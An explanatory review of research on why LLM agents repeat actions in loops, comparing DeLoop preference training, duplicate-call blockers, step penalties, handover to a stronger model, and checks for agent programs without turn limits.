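DeLoop, the training method Chen and colleagues used for these tests, needs no reward or judge. It searches an agent's past runs for a looping action and treats that action as the worse choice. The better choice is the first later action in the same run that is different and isn't itself a loop. In the server example, marking the server as visited is a better choice than repeating the search.

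The method then trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). If $x$ is the history before the looping action, $y^-$ the looping action and $y^+$ the better one, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the looping action to the better one. In practice, training made the looping action far less likely and barely changed the probability of the better one.

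Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs, so the method can use runs from which an outcome reward model learns little about individual steps. It also doesn't depend on visible progress, so a scroll that ended a series of useless clicks would become the better choice even if it completed no subgoal. But if the agent escaped a loop by giving a wrong answer, training would favour that answer, which may be one reason why trained agents stop early.

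Both the better action and the looping action in each training pair matter for reducing loops. Training the model only to imitate the better actions still left loops in 37.7% of runs. Keeping the looping actions but pairing them with random actions from the same history left loops in 41.9%.

These are the results of other remedies for Qwen3-8B on the same tasks:

| Remedy | Runs that execute a loop | Success | Steps per task |
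|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Reminder when the agent is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Blocking duplicate calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Penalty for each looping step | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with pairs from other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

The blocker refuses to run a duplicate call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Slightly fewer runs contained an executed loop with the blocker than with DeLoop, but the blocker barely changed the length of runs, because the agent kept proposing duplicate calls. The agent did this in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. This is further evidence that a weak agent often has no better action to take when it is prevented from looping.

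During reinforcement learning, the penalty falls on the specific action that was repeated, like TGPO's penalty for redundant steps. A single reward for the whole run, based on whether it contained loops, was much less effective and left loops in 47.3% of runs. This supports scoring individual steps, at least for a failure that a program can identify exactly. Penalizing the repeated action also avoids a problem with rewarding the level of progress, which can reward an agent for repeating the same loop.

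The test closest to browsing used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 web research questions. Training on CodeGym pairs alone cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate on these questions from 22.4% to 6.4%, and adding pairs from other environments cut it to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. Searching for documents is simpler than operating a website, where actions can change the site and pages rarely match exactly.

### Handing over to a stronger model

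If an agent repeats actions because it can't find a better one, another model could suggest one. In November 2026, *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues) tested this with Jev, the decision model that Fan and colleagues used to check clicks. Jev chooses from a list of actions quickly and with little computation, without writing out its reasoning. If it proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same observed state, a language model takes over for up to two actions before Jev resumes.

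The tests used text games instead of websites. In ALFWorld the agent does household tasks, in MapReader it finds its way around and retrieves objects, and in the cooking game it prepares ingredients. The last two rows are averages over seven language models, which included GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5:

| Agent | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
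| Jev, with its next-best action in place of a repeat | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with handover | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model alone | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

A web agent with a PRM could do something close to the second row by refusing the repeated action and executing the one with the next-highest score. This clearly helped, but on MapReader it left 38% of the tasks unfinished while almost eliminating repetition. With handover, the agent repeated itself more often but finished nearly every task. The tasks left unfinished without handover were therefore not impossible, and Jev mostly needed a better action where it got stuck.

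Timing seems to matter too. With GLM-5.3 as the stronger model, Yu and colleagues compared handover with help at random moments. The language model took about 4.5 actions per MapReader task in both cases, but the success rate was 99% with handover and 74% with random help. Random help came one action at a time, so part of the difference may come from having two actions in a row.

Handing over control can't repair a mistake made before any loop begins. In the cooking game, GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games when it played from start to finish, but only 83 when it took over from Jev. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev, such as ruining an ingredient. A web agent that orders the wrong item on its first attempt would have the same problem.

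### Programs with no stopping rule

Some endless loops come from the program around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool that searches an agent's source code for cycles that can keep calling a model or another program with no effective limit. The tool reported 74 suspected cases in 6,549 public code repositories, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

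In one project, the program calls the model again whenever the model's reply requests another tool. After each web search, the program adds the request to the message history, which makes the next call more expensive. The program has no call limit or time limit, so it stops only when a reply doesn't request a tool.

Many agent frameworks offer a maximum number of turns, but developers can leave it out, set it too high or apply it to the wrong part of the program. The 47 projects are under 1% of the repositories, though this is a minimum because the tool may have missed cases. Hou and colleagues also excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that don't show in the code, such as clicking a dead button. A turn limit would eventually stop such an agent but wouldn't help it finish the task.

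### When repeating an action is right

Repeating an action makes sense if the result can change. For example, a second search can return new results after the agent has changed something. Chen and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B could distinguish useful repeats from loops. They compared 150 points where the agent had looped with 80 points where an earlier repeat of the action had given a different result, so that trying again was reasonable. The table shows how often the untrained model chose the action:

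| What the history contained | At looping points | At points where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the action | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| A note that the agent had considered it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same note, with the expected result | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| The full record of earlier attempts | 16.5% | 51.7% |

The model could tell reasonable retries from loops only when it had the full record. Stating one expected result discouraged the retries even more than the loops. This suggests that, for a PRM, a list of past actions is a poor substitute for a history that includes what each attempt did.

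Training against loops can make an agent too reluctant to check again. After DeLoop training, the model chose the reasonable retry 36.1% of the time when it had the full record, down from 51.7%. Repeats that returned new information fell from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps. Runs also became much shorter, so the number of useful repeats per run fell from about 1.6 to 0.3. Some of the lost repeats may have been unnecessary, but an agent that monitors a changing page would need such repeats.

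A page that is still loading is a difficult case for all of these rules. Suppose an agent waits three times, sees the same loading symbol after the first two waits, and sees the finished page after the third. DeLoop's rule would label the second wait as a loop, although the agent was right to keep waiting. A blocker would be worse, because it would block the second wait and return the loading symbol again. It would also block the second of two identical scrolls. A handover on the third attempt would do less harm, since the stronger model can wait again.

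How long an agent should wait for a page to load depends on how likely the page is to finish loading. Suppose 95% of loading pages work, and 90% of the working pages that are still loading finish during each five-second wait. The first wait then succeeds 86% of the time. If all earlier waits have failed, the second has a 59% chance of success, the third 14% and the fourth less than 2%. So the second wait is well worth the time, the value of the third depends on what else the agent could try, and the fourth is almost certainly a loop, even though the action and the page are the same each time.

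Some repeats also do more harm than others. Waiting again takes a few seconds, but a second click on "Place order" could buy the item twice if the first click worked and the confirmation was slow to appear. The agent should check the order history before it clicks again.
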